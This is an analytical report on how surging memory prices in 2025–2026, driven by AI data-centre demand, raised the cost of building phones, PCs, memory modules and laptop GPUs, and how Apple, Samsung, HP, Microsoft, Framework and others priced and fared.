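If the parts of a mid-range phone cost $100 in 2025, they cost $152 a year later. About $61 of that was memory and $91 was everything else. IDC's late-2025 figure for memory's share of the parts cost was 15–20%, which is $15–20 of the original $100 and leaves $80–85 for the other parts. Memory would then account for $41–46 of the $52 increase, or roughly 80–90%.

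The cost of parts for premium phones rose almost as fast, although memory normally makes up a smaller share of it. This may be partly because Counterpoint based its premium estimate on a phone with 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of flash, which is more memory than many flagships have. The DRAM is also LPDDR5X, a newer type than the LPDDR4X in cheap phones. It is now the most expensive part of this phone, ahead of the main processor.

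Makers of mid-range phones have responded by using weaker processors and cameras. The cost of memory is slowing the arrival of new display and camera technology in flagships. Counterpoint also expects some makers to put cheaper flash in their high-capacity versions. One option is QLC flash, which stores four bits per cell instead of the usual three. The same number of cells can then hold a third more data, but QLC is slower and wears out sooner.

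### What the iPhone 18 Pro costs to build

In July, two months before the launch, Counterpoint estimated that an iPhone 18 Pro Max with 1 terabyte of storage would cost nearly $300 more to build than the equivalent iPhone 17 Pro Max. The flash alone would cost more than $250, according to *iPhone 18 Pro Max Component Costs Could Rise Nearly $300* (2026), from the Apple news site MacRumors. The same article cites Wall Street Journal estimates that the cost of DRAM in the starting model would rise from $39 to $145, and the cost of flash from $13 to $51.

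These figures roughly explain the $300 increase. Every version has the same DRAM, which adds $106. A terabyte is four times the starting 256 gigabytes, so its flash would have cost about $52 at the old price. A rise to $250 adds about $198. The total of $304 is slightly more than Counterpoint's estimate of the increase for the whole phone. The phone also has a new processor made with a more expensive 2-nanometre process, which Counterpoint ranks as the second-largest cause of the increase. Savings on the display and other parts offset some of this, but the two sets of estimates probably do not fit together exactly. Even so, memory accounts for nearly all of the net increase. It would also make up close to half of the total bill, which PhoneArena's *Even with a big price hike* puts at well over $800.

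Analysts disagree more about the smaller versions, which start with a bill of less than $485:

- Counterpoint Research's *Chipflation* (2026) estimates that the 256- and 512-gigabyte models cost $200–250 more to build than their predecessors.
- TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026) puts the increase for the 256-gigabyte iPhone 18 Pro at about 38%, which is at most $185.
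- TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* has about 25% for a base Pro model, or at most $120, and attributes almost all of it to memory.

TrendForce also estimates that memory rose from around 10% to 34% of the cost of parts. If the old parts cost $100, the new ones cost $138, of which $47 is memory. Everything else went from $90 to $91. By both TrendForce's and TechInsights' estimates, then, the increase is almost entirely memory, though the firms disagree about how large the increase is.

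### How much Apple passed on

Apple raised prices much less on the versions with less storage than on those with more. The table compares the launch prices of the iPhone 17 Pro Max, from MacRumors' *Apple's New 2025 iPhone Lineup* (2025), with those of its successor, from BGR's *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo* (2026). The cost increases come from Counterpoint.

| Storage | iPhone 17 Pro Max | iPhone 18 Pro Max | Price increase | Estimated cost increase | Pass-through |
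|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GB | $1,199 | $1,299 | $100 | $200–250 | 40–50% |
| 512 GB | $1,399 | $1,499 | $100 | $200–250 | 40–50% |
| 1 TB | $1,599 | $1,899 | $300 | nearly $300 | about 100% |
| 2 TB | $1,999 | $2,499 | $500 | – | – |

The smaller iPhone 18 Pro follows the same pattern. Its starting price rose $100 to $1,199, but the 1-terabyte version went from $1,499 to $1,799, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro's $100 Price Increase is Actually $300* (2026).

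Pass-through on the smaller versions could be higher than the table suggests. It would be at least 54% with TrendForce's cost estimate and at least 80% with TechInsights'. The result for the 1-terabyte model depends on Counterpoint's estimate alone. All of these estimates predate the launch, so they are forecasts rather than teardown measurements.

Before the launch, Counterpoint suggested that similar price increases on every version would mean Apple was protecting its margins, while a small increase on the base model and large ones at the top would mean it was trying to win customers from Android. Apple took the second approach with its new phones. The step from 512 gigabytes to 1 terabyte used to cost $200 and now costs $400, and the step to 2 terabytes costs $600. TechInsights' *The Apple iPhone Unveiled* also highlights this pattern. According to Counterpoint's figures, Apple absorbs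 $100–150 of the extra cost on each lower-storage phone and almost none on a 1-terabyte one.

Apple raised the prices of its older phones. It usually cuts the price of the standard iPhone by $100 when the phone is a year old. This time it raised the iPhone 17 from $799 to $899, which is $200 more than the phone would have cost after the usual cut. The two-year-old iPhone 16 also went up by $100, to $799, and the 1-terabyte iPhone Air by $300, to $1,699. TrendForce had predicted in August that Apple might use older models to recover some of the cost of memory.

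About three months before these increases, Apple raised prices on 14 other products, including every Mac and iPad, but not the iPhone. MacRumors reports that Apple blamed those rises on data centres' demand for memory.

Apple's profit on a phone can stay the same in dollars and still shrink as a percentage of the price. On the 1-terabyte Pro Max, parts went from about a third of the price to more than 42%, even though Apple raised the price by as much as the estimated cost of the parts rose. Bai, an analyst at Counterpoint, expected the phone's gross margin to be only slightly lower than its predecessor's if prices rose by $200 on average. That looks optimistic for the percentage margin, especially if most buyers choose the smaller versions, which went up by only $100.

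### Supply agreements, margins and instalments

Large phone makers are better protected against memory shortages than against higher memory prices. In October, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Samsung had five-year supply contracts for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM. A phone maker without such a contract has to compete for the other 30% of the general-purpose DRAM.

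But even Apple reportedly had to agree in September to pay Samsung more for memory (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may have made making iPhones even costlier*). In July, some Chinese makers had rejected the increases that Samsung proposed for the third quarter, according to Farooqui (2026) in *Chinese phone makers are rejecting Samsung's latest memory price increase*. A maker can refuse if it is willing to build fewer phones, as Chinese companies were already doing at the cheap end of the market. Apple has more to lose, because without a memory chip it cannot sell a phone that costs over $1,000.

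Counterpoint argues that Apple has lost buying power because Nvidia has replaced it as the customer memory makers most want to please. It expects memory makers to supply data centres first, then carmakers, then makers of PCs and phones. Apple could buy from China's CXMT, but it would face regulatory obstacles, and CXMT has limited capacity and probably reserves most of it for Chinese customers.

Apple can earn less on each iPhone for a year or two because its margins are high and owners keep paying for apps, storage and subscriptions. Counterpoint estimates that business at $120 billion a year. Companies that earn little after the sale have to recover their costs from the price of the phone.

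Instalments make the increase less visible to buyers. Apple (2026) sells the iPhone 18 Pro in the United States for $1,199 or $49.95 a month for 24 months, so the extra $100 adds about $4 a month. Apple also offers a lease from $34.99 a month. To keep their customers, mobile carriers pay part of the price through credits of up to $1,200 for people who trade in an iPhone 14 or later. Counterpoint calculates that even a $200 increase adds about $5 a month over the three years or so that people keep an iPhone, and concludes that most of Apple's customers would accept it. This conclusion is more plausible in the United States, where carriers subsidise phones heavily, than in countries where people pay the full price at once.

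### Whether Samsung's phones get cheaper memory

Although Samsung makes more DRAM than any other company, the available figures show no sign that its phone business received a growing discount on memory. In the first half of 2026, Samsung's devices division paid 211% more for mobile memory than its 2025 average, according to 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 갤럭시도 메모리는 '제값'…삼성전자의 속사정*. The average selling price of the chip division's memory rose by 220%, so both prices roughly tripled.

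The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers only mobile memory, while the second covers everything the chip division sells, including server DRAM. Similar growth rates also don't rule out a small discount that already existed in 2025 and stayed the same.

박's account of the negotiations between Samsung's phone and chip divisions is better evidence. The phone division's managers began asking for a lower price on memory in autumn 2025, and by 2026 senior executives from both divisions were meeting about it. But other phone makers were turning to Samsung because SK hynix and Micron were concentrating on HBM and server DRAM, and Samsung could not fill all of their orders. A special price for its own phones would have been unfair to customers such as Apple and might have led to legal disputes. The chip division also could not easily make more mobile DRAM without making less of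 the server memory it was selling at high prices.

Samsung's phone unit did get a steady supply of memory, though, while Chinese rivals were cutting shipments for lack of it. 박 links this advantage to Samsung's growing share of the phone market.

### Xiaomi and Huawei

Xiaomi and Huawei tried to avoid large price rises in different ways. Popal and colleagues report that Xiaomi cut shipments of older models that it could have kept selling only at much higher prices. Its shipments fell by 19.1% in the first quarter, the steepest drop among the five largest makers. Part of that drop was Xiaomi's own decision, so the figure overstates how many customers rejected its phones.

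Huawei held or cut prices on new models while its rivals raised theirs, which let it gain customers in China without a price war. IDC calls this a "disciplined pricing strategy" and expects shipments of HarmonyOS phones to nearly triple to 51 million in 2026.

Unlike most Android makers, Huawei also needs developers to write apps for its own operating system. They are more likely to do so if more people use HarmonyOS, so selling a phone at a thin margin may still be worthwhile. Access to Chinese-made memory may have helped too, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo are also Chinese. Some of the growth in HarmonyOS probably comes from Huawei moving its own customers off older, Android-based software, so not all of the 51 million phones were sales taken from rivals.

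### Who gained share

The table shows estimates of shipments in the first quarter of 2026 by Popal and colleagues at IDC, and the change from a year earlier according to IDC and a second research firm.

| Maker | Shipments, January–March 2026 | Change (IDC) | Change (TechInsights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 62.8 million | +3.6% | – |
| Apple | 61.1 million | +3.3% | +9.0% |
| Xiaomi | 33.8 million | −19.1% | – |
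| OPPO, including Realme | 30.7 million | −9.9% | – |
| vivo | 21.2 million | −6.8% | – |
| Smallest makers | – | – | −25.5% |
| Whole market | 289.7 million | −4.1% | −5.5% |

IDC ranked Samsung first in the phone market, while TechInsights had Apple overtaking it, but both found that Apple grew as the market shrank. TechInsights attributes how well each maker did mainly to its exposure to memory costs, rather than to its brand or where it sells. The smallest makers did worst because they buy too little memory to bargain and have too few expensive models to rely on.

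Memory does not fully explain which phone makers grew in early 2026. Strong demand for the iPhone 17 helped Apple's shipments in China grow by more than 30%, and Popal and colleagues report that Honor grew by 24% worldwide by expanding abroad. Honor is much smaller than Apple or Samsung, so a company could grow without their scale.

The gap widened in the third quarter, when Samsung and Apple gained more share and the declines at Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo became steeper, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Samsung's share reached 22.1%, compared with 19.2% for the whole of 2025, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. If Samsung's share grew by that much while the market shrank by 22%, it would still have shipped about 10% fewer phones.

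In August, IDC forecast that Android phone shipments would fall by 24.3% in 2026 as a whole, and iPhone shipments by only 1.3%. That would give Apple's iOS a record 23.6% of the market, almost four percentage points more than in 2025. IDC also expected phone sales of $613 billion at an average price of $581, which implies about 1,055 million phones. On these figures, Android makers would ship roughly 240 million fewer phones than in 2025, and Apple about 3 million fewer.

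### Thinner margins at Apple and Samsung

Samsung gained share in 2026 but lost money on phones. In the second quarter, its mobile and network business made an operating loss of 700 billion won ($480 million), compared with a profit of 2.8 trillion won a year earlier, according to ICTbusiness' *Memory Boom Was a Double-Edged Sword for Samsung's Results*. Revenue still rose by 14%. The Korean news site mt.co.kr (2026) reports that this was the phone unit's first quarterly loss and that memory prices were the main cause.

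Samsung's smartphone loss narrowed to 600 billion won in the third quarter, when the Galaxy Z Fold8 and other expensive models sold well, 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실*. Some observers had feared a loss of more than a trillion won. Over the first nine months of the year, revenue for the whole devices division, which also makes televisions and appliances, was over 9 trillion won higher than in the same period of 2025, but operating profit was about 10 trillion won lower, according to 전 (2026) in *매출 9조 늘고 영업익 10조 줄었다...노태문 DX의 9개월*.

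Part of this loss is money moving from one Samsung division to another. When the phone unit pays three times as much for a Samsung chip, the chip division earns the difference. Samsung as a whole still loses money it could have made by selling the same chip to someone else at the market price. But it can afford to continue, since its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter. Xiaomi and OPPO have no memory business to make up for losses on phones.

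Memory makes up a smaller share of the price of more expensive phones. The Wall Street Journal estimates that the memory in a base iPhone 18 Pro costs about $196, or 16% of the phone's $1,199 price. The iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, starts at $1,999 with the same amount of memory, which would be only 10% of its price.

Samsung plans to focus its 2027 phone range on its top models, as 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 스마트폰 최상위 모델에 무게…메모리값 상승 대응*. It will keep selling cheaper phones but try to persuade their buyers to choose more expensive ones. Samsung expects the market's unit sales to keep falling while its revenue grows.

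Apple also faces further cost increases. TrendForce expects memory to exceed 40% of the iPhone 18 Pro's bill of materials in the first half of 2027. If the other parts cost the same, the total would rise by at least another 10%. Apple would then have to accept a lower margin or raise the price of a phone already on sale, as it did with Macs and iPads in June.

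## Laptops, desktop PCs and memory modules

On 24 February 2026 HP, one of the world's largest PC makers, told investors that memory had made up 15–18% of the cost of materials in its PCs and that it now put the share at about 35%. Several news outlets took the second figure to describe PCs that HP was already building. Tom's Hardware's *HP says memory costs doubled in one quarter* (2026) reports that memory "now" accounts for 35% of the cost of materials, and Invezz's *How are PC, smartphone makers handling memory chip shortage?* does the same.

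In HP's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Karen Parkhill, forecast the share at "roughly 35% for the year" and expected the largest impact in the second half. When an analyst asked about memory costs in the quarter that had just ended, she replied that they had risen roughly as HP had planned, and that the doubling she had mentioned was "more looking forward".

Nine months later, by the quarter from August to October 2026, memory was "closer to 40 percent" of the bill of materials, according to *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026). The table applies these shares to a PC whose parts cost $100 at the start of HP's fiscal year in November 2025, assuming the cost of the non-memory parts stayed the same.

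| | November 2025 | February forecast | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $16.50 | $45.00 | $55.70 |
| All other parts | $83.50 | $83.50 | $83.50 |
| Whole bill | $100 | $128.50 | $139.20 |
| Memory's share | 16.5% | 35% | 40% |

HP therefore forecast that its memory bill would be about 2.7 times as large and that a PC would cost about 28% more to build. By the autumn the memory bill was about 3.4 times its original size and a PC cost 39% more to build than it originally had. These estimates assume that memory's initial share of the cost was at the midpoint between 15% and 18%. With an initial share of 15%, the autumn increase in the cost of a PC would be 42%, and with 18% it would be 37%.

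The assumption about other parts matters more. HP has been looking for cheaper components since the shortage began. If it cut the cost of everything except memory by 10%, a 40% memory share would mean the whole PC cost only 25% more. HP has also introduced versions of its PCs with less memory. If its average PC now has fewer gigabytes, the price per gigabyte has risen by more than the cost of memory per PC.

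Two days after HP's call, Gartner (2026) gave a much lower figure than HP, predicting that memory would peak at 23% of a PC's bill of materials, up from 16% in 2025. It also predicted that the combined price of DRAM and SSDs would rise by 130% by the end of 2026. These two predictions are hard to reconcile. If memory accounts for $16 of every $100 of parts and other prices don't change, a 130% rise takes it to about $37, or 30% of the new total. To keep the share to 23%, makers would have to install about a third less memory in each PC or pay well below the market price. At HP, memory's share went far past 23% even though the company had supply agreements and was cutting specifications.

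### Stockpiles and list prices

Lenovo, the largest PC maker, stocked up early. In November 2025 its finance chief, Winston Cheng, told Bloomberg that it held about 50% more memory and other critical components than usual. HP also built up stocks for its most important models, and by February it had agreements covering all the memory it needed for fiscal 2026. It had also halved the time it takes to approve a new component, so that it could switch suppliers or change a PC's specification faster.

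An analyst asked whether HP's agreements fixed the price of memory as well as the volume. Ketan Patel, who runs HP's PC business, said they protected the company's supply, but he did not mention price. The later rise in memory's share suggests that the agreements had not kept HP's prices low. Stockpiles only delay the increase, so a company with three months of extra memory pays the new price three months later.

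Dell raised prices on business computers in December 2025. Invezz puts the increases on notebooks and desktops with 32 gigabytes of memory at $130 to $230, or $4 to $7 per gigabyte. Asus raised the prices of selected products from 5 January 2026. Invezz reports that some companies held back from raising consumer PC prices to stay competitive, even as their costs rose.

HP treated price rises as the last step, after trying cheaper designs, different components and competition between suppliers, according to Ehsan (2026) in *HP Earnings*. But its customers were paying far more by the autumn. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) reports that revenue from PCs in the August–October quarter was 14% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were 29% lower. Revenue per PC therefore rose by about 61% (1.14 ÷ 0.71).

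That increase partly reflects businesses buying more expensive machines, and the revenue includes services and accessories, so it does not show how much the price of any one model rose. Consumer sales are a better guide to what households paid, although the same factors affect them to a lesser degree. Ehsan reports that consumer revenue fell by 7% and consumer shipments by 31%, so revenue per consumer PC rose by about 35%. The cost of the parts in an average HP PC rose by about 39% over roughly the same period.

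Passing on most of the cost did not protect HP's margin. The PC business's operating profit fell from 5% of revenue in the quarter to January to 3% in the quarter to October. In August, Parkhill said that memory costs would keep rising in fiscal 2027, though more slowly (Alspach, 2026, *HP Expects 'Slower Rate' Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*). She repeated this in November. Ehsan notes that HP will no longer publish memory's share of its costs, which was the most direct measure of the shortage that any PC maker had provided.

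### Apple and Microsoft

Apple kept its prices unchanged until 25 June 2026, when it raised them on models it was already selling. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Apple increases prices for Macs and iPads* (2026), the company said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly". Microsoft raised prices mainly when it replaced a model. The table compares US starting prices, or prices for the same configuration where storage is given.

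| Computer | Earlier price | 2026 price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 (June) | 17% |
| MacBook Air, 512 GB storage | $1,099 | $1,299 (June) | 18% |
| MacBook Pro, 1 TB storage | $1,699 | $1,999 (June) | 18% |
| Mac mini, 16 GB memory, 256 GB storage | $599 | $799 (June) | 33% |
| Surface Laptop, 13-inch | $899.99 | $1,199.99 (October) | 33% |
| Surface Pro, 12-inch | $799.99 | $1,149.99 (October) | 44% |
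| Surface Pro, larger model | $999 | $1,499 (June) | 50% |
| Surface Laptop, larger models | $999 | $1,599 (June) | 60% |

Apple raised the price of the Mac mini in two steps, according to reports in the Apple press cited in *Apple Hardware Price Hikes* (Tsai, 2026). In May, it dropped the $599 version, leaving a $799 model with twice the storage as the cheapest. In June, it brought back the lower-storage version at $799. The starting price did not change that month, but that version cost $200 more than it had in April.

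Apple could wait longer than most companies to raise prices because it had always charged much more for extra memory and storage than they cost. Adam Engst, who edits the Apple newsletter TidBITS, pointed out in June that flash drives sold separately had become nearly as expensive as Apple's upgrades, and sometimes more expensive. The once-large profit on upgrades could no longer cover the higher cost of the base model. Apple's gross margin on hardware had by then slipped only from 40.7% in the holiday quarter to 38.7% in the next, so it raised prices to keep a high margin rather than to avoid a loss.

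Microsoft's increases are larger, but its new models also have new processors. *Microsoft's new Surface Pro and Surface Laptop cost $500 and $600 more* (Hardawar, 2026) compares the June models with the previous generation, which went on sale in 2024. Other things also changed in those two years, so memory can't account for the whole difference. The smaller Surface Laptop allows a closer comparison.

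### The 13-inch Surface Laptop, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the 13-inch Surface Laptop started at $899.99 with 16 gigabytes of memory. In June 2026 Microsoft added a configuration that was cheaper than the others then on sale. It had 8 gigabytes of memory, 256 gigabytes of storage and the same processor as the year before, and it cost $949, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is selling new 8GB Surface laptops* (2026). That was $49 more than the 2025 model with twice the memory.

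It was poor value even then. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft launches cheaper Surface models*, found a discounted Dell XPS 13 with 32 gigabytes of memory for $50 more. Dell's temporary offer, on a laptop with a faster processor, shows how much prices for the same amount of memory could differ while some sellers still had older stock.

In October, Microsoft replaced the laptop with a new version and dropped the 8-gigabyte option.

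| | 2025 | June 2026 (added version) | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | $899.99 | $949 | $1,199.99 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Processor | Snapdragon X Plus | Snapdragon X Plus | Snapdragon X2 Plus |
| Screen brightness | 400 nits | 400 nits | 500 nits |

TechSpot's *Microsoft's smaller Surface Pro and Surface Laptop get faster Snapdragon chips* (2026) attributes part of the October increase to a higher base configuration. That is true compared with June but not with 2025, when the $899.99 laptop already had 16 gigabytes of memory. From 2025 to October, the price rose by $300 and the memory stayed the same.

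Memory could account for all of that $300. At DDR5 contract prices, 16 gigabytes of DRAM cost about $314 more in September 2026 than in October 2025. The Surface uses low-power DRAM, though, and Microsoft may have bought it on better terms. The faster processor and brighter screen presumably added to the cost too, so if memory did account for the full $300, Microsoft would have had to absorb some of the increase or save money elsewhere.

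### Framework's preorders

Framework, a small American company that makes laptops customers can repair and upgrade themselves, could not wait nearly as long. Its Laptop 13 Pro uses LPCAMM2, a plug-in module of LPDDR memory that few other laptops use. Customers can order the laptop with memory or add their own parts to the DIY Edition.

On 22 July 2026 Framework raised the price of a 32-gigabyte memory module from $439 to $800 and that of a 64-gigabyte module from $849 to $1,600. Its suppliers had demanded more than twice their previous price, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026). Framework's $361 increase for 32 gigabytes is well above the $130 to $230 that Dell had added for the same amount of memory seven months earlier.

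Framework also reduced the memory in some orders that customers had already placed. Some later preorders went from 64 to 32 gigabytes, and some orders for DIY laptops and separate mainboards went from 32 to 16 (Mangalam, 2026, *Framework is downgrading some Laptop 13 Pro orders*). The chief executive said that absorbing the suppliers' price increases would put "our ability to operate at real financial risk" (Freedman, 2026, *Framework nearly doubles memory pricing for 32GB, 64GB Laptop 13 Pro overnight*). HP, by contrast, could accept a lower margin on PCs for a year because it also had a profitable printer business.

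Framework also lowered some prices. *Framework's Laptop 13 Pro DIY Edition now costs less than before* (Nasir, 2026) reports that a month before the July increase, cheaper drives from the Taiwanese supplier Adata let the company lower the price of the DIY Edition and give customers 1 terabyte of storage instead of 500 gigabytes. In September, Framework found a limited quantity of cheaper LPCAMM2 memory, cut its prices again and refunded customers who had paid more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Framework cuts 32GB and 64GB memory prices for new Laptop 13 Pro*. A small buyer's price depends on the particular batch it can get, so these cuts are weak evidence of where the whole market was heading.

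### Laptops under $500

A $450 laptop needs nearly as much memory as a $900 one because Windows and a web browser use the same amount on both. An increase in memory prices therefore adds a similar dollar amount to the cost of each. At DDR5 contract prices, 8 gigabytes of DRAM cost $157 more in September 2026 than in October 2025, an increase equal to more than a third of the cheaper laptop's price.

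The maker also has little profit to give up. At the 3% operating margin that HP earned on PCs in the autumn, it would make $13.50 in operating profit on a laptop it sells for $450. As with cheap phones, the screen, processor and case are already basic, and many buyers of laptops at this price can't afford a more expensive one.

Suppose the parts of a $450 laptop cost $300 in 2025, of which 16%, or $48, was memory. If the memory bill grew as HP's did, it would reach about $163, and the parts would cost $415. Adding the extra $115 to the price, with no extra profit, would raise it to $565. For the price to stay under $500, memory could cost no more than about twice what it did in 2025. The $300 is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it, because it depends on the $48 of memory and the $50 between the old price and the limit.

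Gartner predicted in February that PCs under $500 would disappear by 2028 because makers of entry-level laptops could no longer absorb the cost of memory. It advised them to sell fewer PCs rather than give up margin to keep customers who care mostly about price. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that IDC's December forecast described makers as "decapitating" the low end of the PC and phone markets.

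Three laptops that makers have since designed to be affordable fit the prediction, as none is close to $500. The OmniBook 5, the first product of HP's effort to build cheaper PCs, costs $699. Apple's cheapest laptop went from $599 to $699, and the cheapest Surface Laptop that Microsoft could offer in June cost $949.

Shops were still offering deals on laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory in the 2026 holiday season, which seems strange if even 8 gigabytes had become too expensive for a cheap laptop. HP's account of its autumn quarter suggests that the deals were meant to clear unsold stock. Consumer demand weakened towards the end of October, retailers reported slower sales, and HP planned more promotions. A shop that discounts a laptop it already owns is recovering money it has spent, and the memory inside may date from months earlier. The discount therefore doesn't show that a manufacturer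 could build the same laptop again and sell it at that price.

The deals are therefore compatible with Gartner's forecast that the segment will disappear by 2028. They are also evidence that consumers had not yet lost access to 16 gigabytes of memory. A better test of the forecast will be whether makers announce new models under $500 in 2027, after they have sold their old stock. Gartner assumed a much smaller increase in memory costs than HP later reported, so these laptops are under more pressure than the forecast allowed for. Many of them would still return if memory prices fell to about twice their 2025 level.

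### AI features need the memory that makers want to remove

PC makers spent 2024 and 2025 promoting AI PCs, whose processors have a special unit for running AI models on the device. A model must be held in DRAM while it runs. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 3.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes, that leaves 4.5 gigabytes for Windows and any other open programs. The DRAM needed to hold such a model cost about $15 at the contract price of October 2025 and $84 in September 2026.

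Microsoft requires at least 16 gigabytes for a Copilot+ PC, its label for computers that can run Windows' local AI features. The cheaper 8-gigabyte Surface models of June 2026 therefore did not qualify. Brett Ostrum, who heads the Surface business, said they were for everyday work, browsing and entertainment, and would be sold alongside the 16-gigabyte versions. Four months later, the new Surface models started at 16 gigabytes again, with the AI features and a higher price.

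In late 2025, TrendForce forecast that mid-range and entry-level notebooks would return to 8 gigabytes of memory and that 16 would become the standard for expensive ones, according to heise's *High RAM prices*. HP introduced low-memory versions, but Ehsan points out that these work against its AI strategy, since on-device AI runs better with more memory.

AI PCs still grew from about 30% of HP's shipments in the autumn of 2025 to nearly 60% a year later, partly because HP shipped fewer other PCs. For every 100 PCs it shipped in the earlier quarter, it shipped 71 a year later. Of these, AI PCs rose from 30 to about 43, an increase of about 40%, while other PCs fell from 70 to about 28, a drop of about 60%.

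The growth was real but smaller than the share suggests. The "AI PC" label depends mainly on the processor, so a PC can qualify and still have too little memory for many AI tasks. Bruce Broussard, HP's interim chief executive, attributes the demand to companies that want to run AI locally because of security, response times and the cost of cloud services. Such customers can justify paying for memory. HP's business revenue rose by 23% in the quarter, while its consumer revenue fell.

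Gartner expected the higher prices to delay AI PCs, which would not reach half of the market until 2028. HP's figure is consistent with this forecast, because HP sells a large share of its PCs to businesses, while the forecast covers all buyers.

Microsoft is also trying to make Windows use less memory, in a project called Windows K2. This would free memory for AI models or make 8-gigabyte laptops more tolerable. It would also help people who keep the computers they already own. Gartner expected consumers to keep their PCs 20% longer by the end of 2026, and businesses 15% longer.

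### Memory modules and drives

People who build or upgrade their own computers buy memory as separate modules, so a rise in memory prices increases what they pay by a larger percentage than it increases the price of a whole computer. At contract prices, the chips in a 32-gigabyte pair of DDR5 modules cost $139 in October 2025 and $768 in September 2026, before the circuit board, assembly and the shop's margin. Not all module brands pay the contract price, but they cannot sell for long below what their chips cost.

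In July, Framework charged $800 for a 32-gigabyte LPCAMM2 module, or $25 per gigabyte, close to the September contract price of $24 per gigabyte for DDR5 chips. Drive prices rose less. Tsai, a Mac software developer, found in June that SSDs cost about twice what he had paid a year earlier and that large hard drives, which contain almost no memory chips, cost nearly three times as much. These are one buyer's figures, but they suggest that data centres were buying up other kinds of storage too.

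In November 2025, several computer shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, limited how many memory modules and drives each customer could buy. They had reason to worry about hoarding and resale, because a module bought that month was likely to be worth more the next. Such limits spread the stock over more customers, but anyone building several PCs has to go to several shops.

Micron announced on 3 December 2025 that it would leave the consumer market by ending sales of memory and SSDs under Crucial, the brand it had run for 29 years. It planned to ship the last products by the end of February 2026. Sumit Sadana, its chief business officer, said Micron wanted to improve supply for larger, strategic customers in faster-growing markets, and attributed the demand to AI data centres.

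Shoppers can still buy modules from Corsair, Kingston, G.Skill and others, but these companies have to buy their DRAM from the chipmakers. Crucial belonged to Micron, which makes DRAM, so its modules did not depend on an outside brand securing chips. Micron can now send those chips to data centres instead. The closure reduced the supply of memory to consumers without reducing the world's output.

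Raspberry Pi's prices show unusually clearly how much buyers pay for each gigabyte of memory. The British company, which makes small, cheap computers for schools, hobbyists and industry, sells the same circuit board with different amounts of LPDDR memory, so the price difference between two versions is the charge for the extra memory. The table gives list prices for the Raspberry Pi 5.

| Memory | November 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
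|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | $60 | $70 | $85 | $110 |
| 8 GB | $80 | $95 | $125 | $175 |
| 16 GB | $120 | $145 | $205 | $305 |

In November 2025 these prices were $40 plus $5 per gigabyte of memory. They rose to $45 plus $10 per gigabyte by February and $45 plus $16.25 per gigabyte by April. Over those five months the charge per gigabyte more than tripled, while the price of the computer without its memory rose by only $5.

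Raspberry Pi also offered less memory than any laptop maker could. In December it introduced a $45 version with 1 gigabyte, which is enough memory to control a machine or run a simple server but not to browse the web comfortably. Its chief executive, Eben Upton, has promised to reverse the price increases when memory becomes cheaper.

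## Graphics processors and Nvidia's 12GB RTX 5070 for laptops

On 28 April 2026 Nvidia announced a version of its RTX 5070 laptop chip with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 8. It gave the memory shortage as its reason for adding more, even though PC makers were cutting memory from their products at the time. The announcement was one paragraph in a post about driver software for a video game, *Conan Exiles Enhanced GeForce Game Ready Driver Released* (Burnes, 2026). Lenovo and MSI had accidentally revealed the new version in March and then deleted the references, according to Notebookcheck's *New Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 GPU launches with 12 GB GDDR7 VRAM*.

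### How the connection sets the amount of memory

A graphics processor keeps a game's textures, shapes and half-finished images in its own DRAM, often called VRAM. Nvidia's current models use a type called GDDR7. Each GDDR7 chip sends and receives data over 32 lines, and the processor's design fixes how many lines it has. The RTX 5070 for laptops has 128, so it takes four memory chips (128 ÷ 32).

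The original version has four 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) chips, for a total of 8 gigabytes. The new one has four 24-gigabit (3-gigabyte) chips, for a total of 12, as The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Officially Launches RTX 5070 Laptop GPU 12GB Configuration, Ships June-ish* (2026) explains. To reach 12 gigabytes with 2-gigabyte chips, Nvidia would have had to widen the memory connection to 192 bits, which requires a different processor. It could also have put two chips on each group of 32 lines, as it does in the 16-gigabyte desktop RTX 5060 Ti, but that would have taken eight of the already scarce 2-gigabyte chips instead of four.

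Larger chips do not make the memory faster. Bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can move each second, depends on the number of lines and the speed of each. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX* lists 384 gigabytes a second for both versions, or 24 gigabits a second on each of 128 lines. The table gives Nvidia's memory and bandwidth figures for its current laptop processors, with the chips each needs.

| Laptop processor | Graphics memory | Bandwidth | Connection | Memory chips |
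|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 24 GB | 896 GB/s | 256 bits | 8 × 3 GB |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 896 GB/s | 256 bits | 8 × 2 GB |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 192 bits | 6 × 2 GB |
| RTX 5070, new version | 12 GB | 384 GB/s | 128 bits | 4 × 3 GB |
| RTX 5070, original version | 8 GB | 384 GB/s | 128 bits | 4 × 2 GB |
| RTX 5060 and RTX 5050 | 8 GB | 384 GB/s | 128 bits | 4 × 2 GB |

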